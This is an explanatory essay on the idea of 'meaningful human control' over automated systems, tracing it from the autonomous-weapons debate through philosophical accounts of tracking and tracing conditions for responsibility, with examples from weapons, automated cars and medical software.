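# Meaningful Human Control: What It Requires of People Who Oversee Automated Systems

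## What does "meaningful human control" mean, and why is a person in the loop not enough?

Meaningful human control is the kind of control over an automated system that keeps people morally responsible for what the system does. The phrase began in the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Philosophers have since extended it to self-driving cars, and the same demand arises wherever software scores a patient's scan or a defendant's risk of reoffending and a person has to answer for the result. In each of these settings there is usually an overseer, a person whose job is to watch the system, check its output or overrule it. An overseer can be present, pay attention and follow every instruction, yet still have no control over anything that matters.

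### How the phrase arose

The British campaign group Article 36, which works on the law of weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to a defence minister's promise to the House of Lords a few weeks earlier that the operation of weapons systems would always be under human control. Article 36 thought a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note undercut that promise. The note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and held that this would be legal if the controlling system assessed the laws of war properly. Article 36 also saw that the promise was easy to undercut because a bare commitment to "human control" excludes almost nothing. Somebody always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a weapon that does everything else by itself.

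Article 36 therefore asked for meaningful control over each individual attack and named three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why a particular object was proposed as a target, the mission's aims, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. A human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

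The words "over individual attacks" mattered because, in Article 36's view, one attack may include several objects, but control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need a fresh look at the target and its surroundings. Others soon dropped those words. UNIDIR's *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, found that people used "meaningful human control" to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over individual attacks, which are different demands.

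Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013) asked diplomats at what point human control over a weapon ceases to be meaningful. A briefing by Article 36 (2015) partly answered this by stating that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer prompts them to.

Two American security analysts, Horowitz and Scharre (2015), made the first careful attempt at a definition from outside the campaign in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*. They worried that without a definition the phrase would be a pleasant-sounding catchphrase, and they looked for one in how soldiers already use weapons. This led them to reject some stricter proposals, including one from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts, that a commander have full awareness of the target area and a means of calling off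 the attack. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody has had full awareness of the target area since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after throwing it. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range knows the target only through sensors, and a computer guides the missile, but the pilot still makes the decision and understands what the sensors and the missile can do.

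From cases like these they drew three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of the weapon.
- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and the operators have the training to control it.

The last component gives part of the control to people who may have finished their work years before the weapon is fired. This is a real improvement on the view that control belongs only to the operator who fires it. But Horowitz and Scharre start by assuming that soldiers do control the weapons that armies now use without controversy, partly because states would never adopt a definition that outlawed those weapons. A standard built on that assumption cannot show that people never properly controlled some accepted weapon.

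In September 2026, a UN group of government experts agreed on a report affirming that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). On 21 November 2026, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons promised to develop rules within two years but left open whether they will be legally binding, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

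### The responsibility gap

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which set out what is now the leading philosophical account of the idea, sorts critics' objections to autonomous weapons into three kinds. The first is that robots of the near future will not be able to make the distinctions that the laws of war require, such as the one between a combatant and a civilian. The second is that it is wrong in principle to let a machine decide whether a human being lives or dies, however good the machine is. The third is that it may be difficult or impossible to hold anyone responsible when something goes wrong. Better engineering might answer the first objection, and the second is largely confined to killing, but the third applies just as well to automated systems in a hospital.

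Philosophers call this last problem the responsibility gap. Someone suffers a wrong through an automated system, but no person meets the conditions for being responsible for it. Andreas Matthias named the problem in 2004, writing about machines that learn. He argued that we ordinarily hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can know what the machine will do and can control it. But a machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on. Its programmer did not write the new rules and its operator cannot predict them, so neither has the knowledge and control that would make blame fair. This can happen even when no one was careless, in which case there is no responsible person for investigators to find.

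Horowitz and Scharre offer a real example, although it does not depend on learning. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, the American Patriot air defence system mistakenly fired on two friendly aircraft, killing the pilots. People had developed, tested and deployed the system. But Horowitz and Scharre describe such a failure as one in which the malfunctioning weapon, rather than its human controller, picks the targets, so possibly no human is responsible for the error. Whether the Patriot case was a true responsibility gap depends on whether anyone along the chain knew, or should have known, that such errors were likely. If someone did, that person was responsible, and the only failure was in not holding them to account.

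### In, on and out of the loop

Descriptions of a person's role in an automated process usually refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, a person must act or approve before the system's output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

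Most of the software that doctors and judges use is decision support, which gives a score, a classification or a recommendation to a person who makes the final decision. This keeps a human in the loop by design, but it doesn't settle whether that person has meaningful control.

A person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. Horowitz and Scharre, drawing on the robot-ethics scholar Peter Asaro, imagine a person who sits in a room and has to press a button every time a light bulb goes on. Each press fires a weapon. This person is fully in the loop, since nothing fires without them, and they even satisfy Article 36's demand for a positive act. But they know nothing about what the weapon will hit or why the bulb lit up, and the same people would die if the bulb were wired directly to the trigger.

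Whether people can have meaningful control without approving each shot is more contested. By Horowitz and Scharre's count, at least thirty countries have defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when there is too little time for a person to respond. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so that they can switch it off, but they do not approve each shot. Horowitz and Scharre regard this as meaningful control. If they are right, a person on the loop can have the control that the person with the light bulb lacks. Article 36 was warier. It noted that the case for such systems depends on the operator understanding the sensors and on limits to where and for how long the system runs, and it objected that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits. The Patriot incident gives the objection some support,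 because Patriot is an air defence system that works under human supervision. If it left an accountability gap in 2003, this sort of supervision may sometimes provide control but does not guarantee it.

Terms like "in the loop" are useful for describing where a person stands in a process, but they don't cover what the person knows, how much time they have or whether they can think clearly under the conditions of the job.

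One such failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. An overseer with automation bias has that evidence, perhaps on the same screen, whereas the person with the light bulb has nothing else to go on. More information would help the person with the light bulb but might do nothing for the overseer.

### What the notion has to capture

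Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw out of this debate three ideas that any account of meaningful human control should capture.

A person can be in the loop without having meaningful control. They may be able to influence some part of the process, but not the parts that matter more morally. For instance, an operator who can abort a launch may have had no say in how the software tells a soldier from a farmer. Or the person may lack the information or the options to do anything useful. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the example of someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on.

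Contributing substantially and intentionally to an outcome is also not enough for meaningful control. A driver who switches on a car's automated mode makes a large difference to what happens next, but has little control over it if they do not know which obstacles the car fails to recognise, or cannot bring their attention back to the road in the second or two that remain. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe these two deficits more generally: a person may lack the psychological capacity to respond appropriately in the circumstances, or may not be in a position to appreciate what the system can really do. Automation bias is a deficit of psychological capacity.

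Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that a rule making the operator answer for an autonomous system may be morally unfair and hard to enforce in court if the operator did not know what the system would do or had no real chance to stop it. Governments can always pass such a rule, and policymakers often want to fill a gap in responsibility by appointing someone to answer for the system. Some kinds of legal liability need only a fairly simple causal connection; a company can owe compensation for a defective product without having known of the defect. Criminal responsibility typically requires more, including knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

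These ideas rule out some arrangements but don't settle at what stage people should exercise control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven report a disagreement about this. Roorda, a legal scholar, held that NATO's existing targeting procedures preserve meaningful control because people plan the operation and choose the means. Asaro and others insisted on a human decision close in time to each attack. Both sides can agree that the person with the light bulb lacks control, but choosing between them requires a theory of control, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say policy-makers and designers did not have.

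### Why the leading account starts from free will

People want meaningful human control to be the kind of control that makes it fair to hold someone responsible. The engineering sense of control is therefore the wrong basis for a theory of it, since a thermostat controls a room's temperature but nobody holds it responsible when the room is cold. We already link control to responsibility in everyday life. For example, we excuse a driver whose brakes fail without warning, but not if we learn that the driver had skipped the inspection.

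The link has a further basis in the law of war, which forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 pointed out that no formula determines when harm becomes excessive, and that the rule therefore calls for a moral judgment by someone who is free to choose otherwise. On this view, even a machine that was always right would change the nature of the law, because nobody would be making the judgment the law demands.

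Philosophers have studied the connection between control and responsibility for centuries under the heading of free will. Human acts have causes in genes, upbringing, brains and circumstances, and incompatibilists hold that nobody can be responsible for an act that such causes fully explain. Some incompatibilists, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), believe that people have a special power to escape these causes. Others, the free-will sceptics, believe that people have no such power and so are never morally responsible for anything. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their acts have causes, depending on what kind of causes they are.

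Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on compatibilism because it allows a person to remain responsible for what a machine does on their behalf, under conditions that one can try to specify. If responsibility rested on a special power that only humans have, handing any decision to a machine might seem to destroy responsibility, and there would be no point in asking how to design the machine well. If the sceptics were right, there would be no responsibility to preserve.

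Older compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume required only that an act come from the agent's own desires and intentions and not from coercion. This standard is too weak, because the person with the light bulb would meet it, and so would many people with serious mental disorders, whom we do not hold responsible even though their acts come from their own minds. Present-day compatibilists therefore require a capacity for rational control over one's actions.

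Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that they take no side in the general debate about responsibility, and none of this is an argument that compatibilism is true. A libertarian could accept the same conditions as necessary and add the special power as a further requirement, so the choice is less partisan than it looks. But a complete sceptic could not accept them as conditions of responsibility at all.

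Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adopt a theory from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who in 1998 called the control that moral responsibility requires "guidance control". A person has guidance control when they act from a mechanism that responds to reasons and is their own. Fischer and Ravizza had in mind a person acting directly. To cover a person who acts through an automated system, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn the two halves of the definition into conditions called tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns the system's response to human reasons, and tracing concerns the people to whom we can trace its behaviour.

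## What does it take for a system to respond to human reasons?

Tracking is the condition that a system's behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons, or the facts that bear on them, change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based it on a theory of moral responsibility and a theory of knowledge. Both theories depend on what would have happened if things had been different. Much of the difficulty in applying the condition to real machines is deciding which differences to consider.

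### Guidance control

The first half of guidance control is acting from a mechanism that responds to reasons. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) uses "mechanism" to mean little more than the way the act came about, such as through ordinary deliberation or through somebody else electrically stimulating the person's brain. To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, Fischer keeps it the same, supposes that the person had good reasons to act differently, and asks whether they would have done so.

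The imagined situation is only evidence about the actual act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa is playing the banjo but would put it down if Jimi Hendrix walked in and asked him to play the guitar. Hendrix never walks in, but because Zappa would have responded, we have grounds for thinking that he is playing for reasons and not from a compulsion.

By contrast, a phobia or a drug can stop people from acting on reasons they recognise. An agoraphobic person might see someone in the street whom they could rescue without serious risk, agree that they ought to go out, and still stay indoors. The phobia keeps them inside whether or not anyone needs help. Similarly, someone who is under the influence of a potent drug through no fault of their own may do something despite recognising strong moral reasons not to. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the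 mind has causal control over such behaviour but not the rational control that responsibility requires.

The agoraphobic person is receptive to the reason, meaning they recognise it, but they do not react to it. The same can happen in a machine. A car's cameras might correctly detect a cyclist while the braking software does not use the detection.

Fischer and Ravizza also had to say how responsive a mechanism must be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of compatibilist theories, they wanted to avoid two extremes. Nobody who knowingly did wrong would be responsible if responsibility required a response to every good reason, because such people fail to respond to the reason that makes their act wrong. But if a response to any reason at all were enough, people with a tiny or insane range of responses would count as responsible. Fischer and Ravizza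 settled on "moderate" responsiveness, which requires a coherent pattern of responses to reasons.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates such a pattern with a woman, Matilda, who is enjoying a waltz and would stop for $1,000 but not for $100. If she would also stop for larger sums, her behaviour makes sense. If she would stop for exactly $1,000 but not for $1,001, something is wrong with the mechanism, even though it responds to a reason. Matilda doesn't have to respond to every reason, though. If she heard that her mother was badly hurt, admitted that she ought to help, and carried on dancing, she would still have guidance control, and we could blame her for staying.

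Fischer and Ravizza make the more doubtful claim that if a mechanism reacts to even one reason to do otherwise, it has a general capacity to react to any reason the person recognises. An apparent counterexample is Brown, who is addicted to an imaginary drug called Plezu and can resist it only when he has an extremely strong reason. Fischer and Ravizza reply that such a reason gives Brown extra energy or focus, so a different mechanism is then at work. The philosopher Michael McKenna objected that they have no basis for saying this. Brown may have a single mechanism that reacts only to strong reasons. Whoever is right about Brown, one correct response from software is not good evidence of a general capacity, because software can give the right answer in one case for a reason that is irrelevant to the next.

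### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

To define responsiveness more exactly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. An older theory held that knowledge is true, justified belief. They show the problem with it using the example of someone watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final on television. Federer is about to win when the viewer goes to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the BBC switches to the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, concludes that he is this year's champion and turns off the television. Play resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge because it is true only by luck.

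Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridged extract from his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, proposes four conditions instead. A person S knows a statement p when:

1. p is true.
2. S believes that p.
3. If p were not true, S would not believe that p.
4. If p were true, S would believe that p.

With an arrow for "if this were so, that would be so", the last two conditions are:

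not-p → not-(S believes that p)

p → S believes that p

Philosophers call condition 3 sensitivity and condition 4 adherence. The tennis viewer's belief is not sensitive, because they would have believed that Federer won even if he had lost.

Conditions 1 and 2 already state that p is true and that S believes it, which is why Melchior (2021) calls adherence a "true-true" conditional. Adherence adds to them because Nozick also applies it to nearby situations, those that differ only a little from the actual one. In an example Nozick takes from Gilbert Harman, newspapers report a dictator's killing and then falsely deny it. Everyone who sees the denial believes it or suspends judgement. One person happens to miss it and still believes the truth, but would have given up that belief after reading a later paper. This person fails adherence and so does not know that the dictator is dead.

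What counts as nearby depends on the surroundings. Henry, driving through the countryside, sees a barn and believes that it is one. If the region is full of convincing papier-mâché barns, he doesn't know this, because he could easily have seen a fake and believed the same thing. If the fakes are all in another country, he may well know it, even though his eyesight and reasoning are the same in both cases.

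### The double requirement

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply Nozick's conditionals to a person who learns about the world through a machine. Suppose that a military officer uses a system to find out whether children are present at a target. Then:

- If children were not present and the officer used the system to find out, it would not report children.
- If children were present and the officer used the system to find out, it would report children.

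Besides responding to the facts, the system must track the moral reasons of the people who deploy it and act on those reasons. If the people at the target turned out to be young men carrying explosives, the officer's reasons might change, and the system's behaviour would then have to change too.

A system that responds to the relevant facts but not to human reasons, or the reverse, is not under meaningful human control. Imagine hospital software that detects bleeding on brain scans very accurately but lists the scans in order of arrival, although the doctors want urgent cases first. It responds to the facts but not to the doctors' reasons. Now imagine software that puts urgent cases first but identifies them by which scanner took the picture. It implements the doctors' priority using an irrelevant fact.

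According to a restatement in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), a system tracks a reason exactly when a change in the reason would change what the system does. Taken literally, this is too weak, since a car that sped up whenever a child stepped into the road would satisfy it. The behaviour also has to change in the right direction and stay the same when nothing relevant changes. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to the mercury in a thermometer, which moves with the temperature but should not move when only the humidity varies.

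Tracking can be a stricter condition than guidance control when the mechanism includes a machine. Fischer imagines a driver who turns right, unaware that a steering fault would have sent the car right anyway. Fischer thinks the driver has guidance control because the fault played no part in the turn. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which the person acts. Driver and car together do not track a reason to turn left, because the car would have gone right even if the driver had had one. The same is true of an overseer who approves a system's output without knowing that the "reject" button is broken. The overseer may be responsible for approving the output, but the system would not have responded to their reasons for rejecting it.

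### The husky and the wolf

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate tracking with an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, so the classifier got good results by detecting snow, which was the wrong property to track.

Suppose a rule labels each of 1,000 photos "wolf" when the background is snow and "husky" when it is grass.

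| Photo | Number | Rule's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf in snow | 480 | Wolf | 480 |
| Wolf on grass | 20 | Husky | 0 |
| Husky on grass | 480 | Husky | 480 |
| Husky in snow | 20 | Wolf | 0 |

The rule classifies 960 of the 1,000 photos correctly (96%) and gets all 40 in which the usual background is reversed wrong. It fails both of Nozick's conditionals. For example, it correctly labels a photo of a wolf in snow, but it would also have labeled a husky in the same snow "wolf", so it lacks sensitivity. It also lacks adherence, because it would have labeled the same wolf "husky" if the wolf had stood on grass.

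A second rule uses the features of the animal and is right 90% of the time for every kind of photo. It scores only 900 out of 1,000, but it gets 36 of the 40 reversed cases right. Anyone who chose between the rules by total score would pick the first, which ignores the animal. In a place where each animal stood in snow half the time, the first rule's score would fall to 50%, while the second would still score 90%.

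Whether the background rule passes depends on which situations count as nearby. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the right answer "in a great variety of possible worlds", with both snow and green vegetation. This is more demanding than Nozick's test, which considers only the closest situations. The background rule could arguably pass Nozick's test, because 480 of the 500 huskies in this collection are on grass. If a given photo had not shown a wolf, it would most likely have shown a husky on grass, and the rule would have answered correctly. The wider condition blocks this argument by also counting less likely situations, such as a husky on snow. But no classifier is right about every imaginable photo, so the condition needs some limit on the variety and some tolerance for error.

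### How much responsiveness is enough?

Most systems that learn from data are probabilistic and make some errors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that such a system can still track human reasons if it responds to the world in a satisfactory way, and that in practice people may have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose. Their view relies on a looser reading of Nozick's conditionals. Under a strict reading, one possible error in a nearby situation would be enough for a system to fail to track those reasons.

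A natural way to write such a threshold, t, is with two conditional probabilities:

P(system reports p, given that p is true) ≥ t

P(system does not report p, given that p is false) ≥ t

These averages are not enough to exclude the background rule. It identifies 480 of 500 wolves and 480 of 500 huskies, or 96% of each, so it would pass a threshold of 95% without ever responding to the animal. The threshold has to apply separately to each kind of case that matters, such as huskies in snow, which the rule always gets wrong. The rule that uses the animal's features would pass a threshold of 85% for every kind of case but fail a threshold of 95%. Fischer and Ravizza's demand for a coherent pattern of responses is useful for machines too, because forty errors in the same situation are more worrying than forty scattered at random.

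Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that who should set the threshold depends on the context and on moral norms. A care robot should arguably respond more readily to a user's distress than a shop robot should. An automated car should always comply with the traffic rules set by a public authority, and sometimes with unwritten conventions, but possibly not with an individual driver's peculiar reading of them. People can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it tracks human reasons, because they disagree about which reasons, and whose, are relevant.

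This makes setting the threshold a moral decision, although engineers have to supply the measurements. A car that brakes at the faintest sign of a pedestrian will hit fewer people but brake more often for shadows, which annoys its passengers and may endanger the driver behind. The manufacturer has a commercial interest in that balance and pedestrians have no say in it, which is a good reason for a public body to set the minimum, at least where strangers bear the risk. The condition still rules out some systems, even though someone has to choose the number. The background rule, for example, gets every husky in snow wrong, so it fails at any threshold above zero for that kind of case.

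Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that a system be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, so somebody has to be able to check that it is. *CARE Drive* (2026) describes a way to test whether vision-language models, which process images and text together, respond systematically to explicit human reasons when they make driving decisions. The method compares a model's inputs and outputs, so the evaluator doesn't need to see its internal workings or retrain it. This suits the tracking condition, which concerns how behaviour would change. But a test of behaviour can miss faults that its chosen cases don't reveal. An evaluator who never tested the background rule on a husky in snow would find nothing wrong with it.

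Testing the software alone also leaves out the person who uses it. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) reports that researchers lack methods for directly evaluating whether the interaction between drivers and automated cars supports meaningful human control. The study combines measures of behaviour with drivers' own reports of how much control they feel they have. Those reports matter, but a driver could feel in control of a car that would not respond to their reasons in an emergency.

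### Changing the surroundings

Engineers can sometimes change a machine's surroundings instead of improving the machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that an automated car that cannot interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if planners design the roads so that it never meets them, for instance by giving automated cars separate lanes. The example of Henry and the barns shows why this could work. Removing the fake barns would not improve Henry's eyesight, but it would remove the nearby situations in which he would be wrong.

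Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car fails to stop for one in every 100 pedestrians who step in front of it. On an open road where 1,000 people do so each year, it will hit about ten of them a year. If barriers reduce the 1,000 to five, it will hit one person every twenty years on average, even though the car is no more responsive than before.

The tracking condition has to apply to the whole socio-technical system, meaning the car together with the people, rules and institutions around it. Otherwise, the barrier would reduce risk without securing tracking, just as an agoraphobic person's behaviour still doesn't respond to reasons if they live on a street where nobody ever needs rescuing. The planners built the barrier because they recognised that the car could not respond to pedestrians. The larger system responds to that reason through them, provided that someone keeps the barrier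 in repair and takes the cars off the road if it fails. If the street were empty by luck rather than through planning and maintenance, accidents would be just as rare, but the system would not be responding to reasons.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turn this idea into a general requirement. Car engineers specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which an automated driving system can work, such as certain types of road and weather. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose a "moral operational design domain", which also covers where the system ought to work. A person can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but that doesn't make it acceptable. The domain limits the "great variety" of situations. Designers have to show that the system responds properly to every kind of case inside the domain and keep the system from operating outside it.

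The boundary will sometimes fail, as when a child climbs over the barrier. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, a system that leaves its moral domain should properly transfer control and responsibility to people. That is possible only if the car or someone watching it notices the child in time to stop, and this car may be bad at noticing pedestrians.

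## When can an outcome be traced back to a responsible person?

If an automated car hands control back to its driver a second before a collision, the driver is in charge of the car but cannot prevent the crash. Anyone responsible for the crash must have had control earlier, like the driver when they chose the automated mode, or in a different role, like the engineers who decided when the car would hand over control. Tracing, the second condition of meaningful human control, requires that such a person exist. At least one person who designs or uses the system must both understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for it.

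### The drunk driver

People ordinarily escape blame if they could not help what they did, or if they did not know what would happen and nobody could have expected them to. Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, conclude from these two excuses that responsibility requires both control and knowledge. They then describe Dan, who gets drunk at a party, drives home and runs over a pedestrian because his reflexes are impaired. Even if Dan could not have avoided the pedestrian by then, we still hold him responsible, because he controlled whether he got drunk and knew, or should have known, that drinking might lead to this.

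Philosophers call this kind of explanation tracing. A person who lacks control when the harm occurs can still be responsible for it if they were responsible for getting into that state. They must have had control at the earlier moment, and the outcome must have been reasonably foreseeable then. *More Trouble with Tracing* (Shabo, 2014) contrasts the drunk driver with one whose judgement is impaired by an unknown side effect of a new medicine. The second driver may have taken the medicine as freely as Dan drank, but they aren't to blame because they could not have foreseen this effect.

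Responsibility can also trace back to someone other than the person who acted. If another person secretly drugged the driver's tea, the driver is not responsible for the crash. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the philosopher Kamm on a case in which a captain orders Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot and threatens to shoot them all if he refuses. Kamm holds that responsibility traces back to the captain, who created the choice. Overseers may be in a similar position if the system's designers have left them only bad options.

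### Making a mechanism one's own

The drunk driver example helps locate a responsible person, but it doesn't specify what that person's state of mind has to be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven address this with the second half of Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, the requirement that the mechanism behind an act be the person's own. They call this requirement the ownership condition.

A mechanism becomes a person's own when they take responsibility for it. To do this, they must believe that their decisions have effects in the world and that other people may react to them morally because of those effects. They must also base both beliefs appropriately on their evidence. They don't have to make a promise or a public statement. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets these requirements. They know that the coin is random and that they chose to rely on it, so they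 cannot blame it for the result.

The ownership condition is meant to exclude people who act under brainwashing, indoctrination or psychological manipulation. They may respond to reasons very well, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that, similarly, a sophisticated system could respond to reasons and still not be under meaningful human control if no person understood and endorsed how it worked.

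### The pilot and the people upstream

Fischer and Ravizza mainly considered one person at different times. With an automated system, many people contribute to the outcome and the machine does part of the work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend tracing to this situation with the example of a pilot whose aircraft has a collision avoidance system, which coordinates with nearby aircraft and swerves to safety. In a split-second emergency, the pilot should normally defer to the system. The pilot can override it, though, and there are rules for when to do so, such as when the pilot of the other aircraft has obviously overridden theirs.

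Suppose the pilot ought to override the system but the cockpit makes this impossible. The pilot then has no control over the collision. But van den Hoven argued in earlier work that pilots have a duty to check beforehand, or have someone else check, whether their working environment will let them do what they ought to do. If this pilot could have checked and did not, responsibility for the collision can trace back to that failure, as Dan's responsibility traces back to his drinking.

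The same duty applies to anyone who operates or oversees an automated system. An overseer whose "reject" button turns out to be broken could perhaps have tested it before the shift began. Designers have a matching duty to build the system so that such checks are reasonably easy.

Pilots cannot check everything themselves, so they have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, who sometimes fail to do their part. If the pilot made every reasonable check and the fault lay somewhere they could not have looked, responsibility may trace to someone further upstream. But it may trace to nobody, because the engineers may also have taken every reasonable care. Since we cannot assume that there is always a responsible person, the tracing condition has to specify what such a person would be like, so that an organisation can make sure it has one before anything goes wrong.

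### One person must meet both parts

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system who:

- understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and the possible effects of using it; and
- understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

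The same person must meet both parts. Let U(x) mean that x understands the system, and R(x) that x recognises their own responsibility for it. The condition is:

there is an x such that U(x) and R(x)

This is stronger than:

there is an x such that U(x), and there is a y such that R(y)

The second statement can be true when the first is false, because x and y may be different people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an autonomous weapon whose programmers know its limits very well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume the commanders will make the morally relevant decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate it.

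| | Understands the weapon's limits | Recognises their own responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Yes | No |
| Commanders | No | Yes |

Nobody in this example intends any misuse, and the army as a whole has the knowledge and sense of responsibility it needs. But the people who know about the danger leave it to the commanders, who don't know it exists. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap. If the programmers had made sure that the commanders understood the limits, the commanders would have met both parts and the gap would have closed.

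Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording doesn't quite support this verdict. Their condition requires only that someone be "in the position to understand" each matter, and the programmers could presumably have worked out that people might blame them. Read literally, the condition is satisfied and there is no gap. But when they discuss the example, they require someone who is actually aware that others will attribute the machine's behaviour to them. This stricter reading makes sense for control, because programmers who feel no responsibility are unlikely to act on what they know. It makes less sense for blame, because a programmer who could easily have seen that the commanders overrated the weapon may be to blame for never considering it.

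The stricter reading fits what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want from tracing. They want there always to be individuals who are able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame afterward.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used wrongly. A commander might know that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and use it for an unlawful attack anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that this weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what the commander wants and the commander knows what it will do. The attack is a crime for which the commander is clearly culpable.

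### Does someone have to decide close to each attack?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the tracing condition to judge the dispute between Roorda, who considers NATO's targeting procedures sufficient, and Asaro, who demands a human "near-time decision" to start each attack. By their account, Roorda argues that someone is responsible whether or not the commander follows the procedures. A commander who follows them will use the weapon only where it can behave as intended, and one who uses it elsewhere has made a culpable decision to which responsibility can be traced.

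Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle that a person can control an outcome from a distance, through a machine, just as Dan is responsible for the crash because of a decision he made hours earlier. They also agree that rules and institutions help to make people responsible by assigning duties that others can hold them to. They therefore reject the claim that a near-time decision is always necessary.

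But they think Roorda assumes too much about commanders. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon. The general would need to judge whether the weapon could comply with the law in that place, whether the mission called for closer supervision, whether the staff could switch the weapon off immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over. The list also includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power, and the training of the people monitoring it. An official procedure can require a general to assess all of this without making them able to do so. The second part of the condition may also fail, since there is some evidence that people who rely on computers for decisions feel less responsible for the results.

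Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven largely agreed with the critics about the weapons of 2018. They thought these weapons could not follow the reasoning that the laws of war require, or adapt to a battlefield where some civilians appear to be taking part in the fighting. A weapon that decided to attack there without supervision would not be under meaningful human control. This conclusion depends on what machines could do at the time, so better machines and better-trained commanders could make it false, whereas Asaro's demand for a near-time decision would apply whatever the technology.

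Making a decision close to the time of an attack does not guarantee control either, as the example of the person with the light bulb shows. Being close to the attack helps when it gives someone up-to-date information and enough time to use it. When it provides neither, the earlier decision to deploy the weapon matters more.

### Four responsibility gaps

So far "responsible" has mostly meant open to blame, but people can be responsible in other ways. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility and a gap in each.

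| Gap | What people should be able to expect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone is to blame for wrongdoing | Nobody could individually have predicted or prevented an avoidable car crash |
| Moral accountability | People can explain their reasons to one another | A doctor cannot explain to a patient the reasons for a diagnosis made with AI |
| Public accountability | Officials explain their decisions to a public forum | A private contractor cannot or will not explain errors in a state's welfare software |
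| Active responsibility | People work to prevent harm and promote shared goals | A manager sincerely believes that a product's bad effects are not her concern |

A gap in active responsibility arises before the event, unlike the first three gaps, which concern what people owe afterwards. Someone may not know they have an obligation, like the manager, or may know but be unable to fulfil it. For example, soldiers who understand that they must use a weapon lawfully may still use it unlawfully because they lack technical training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

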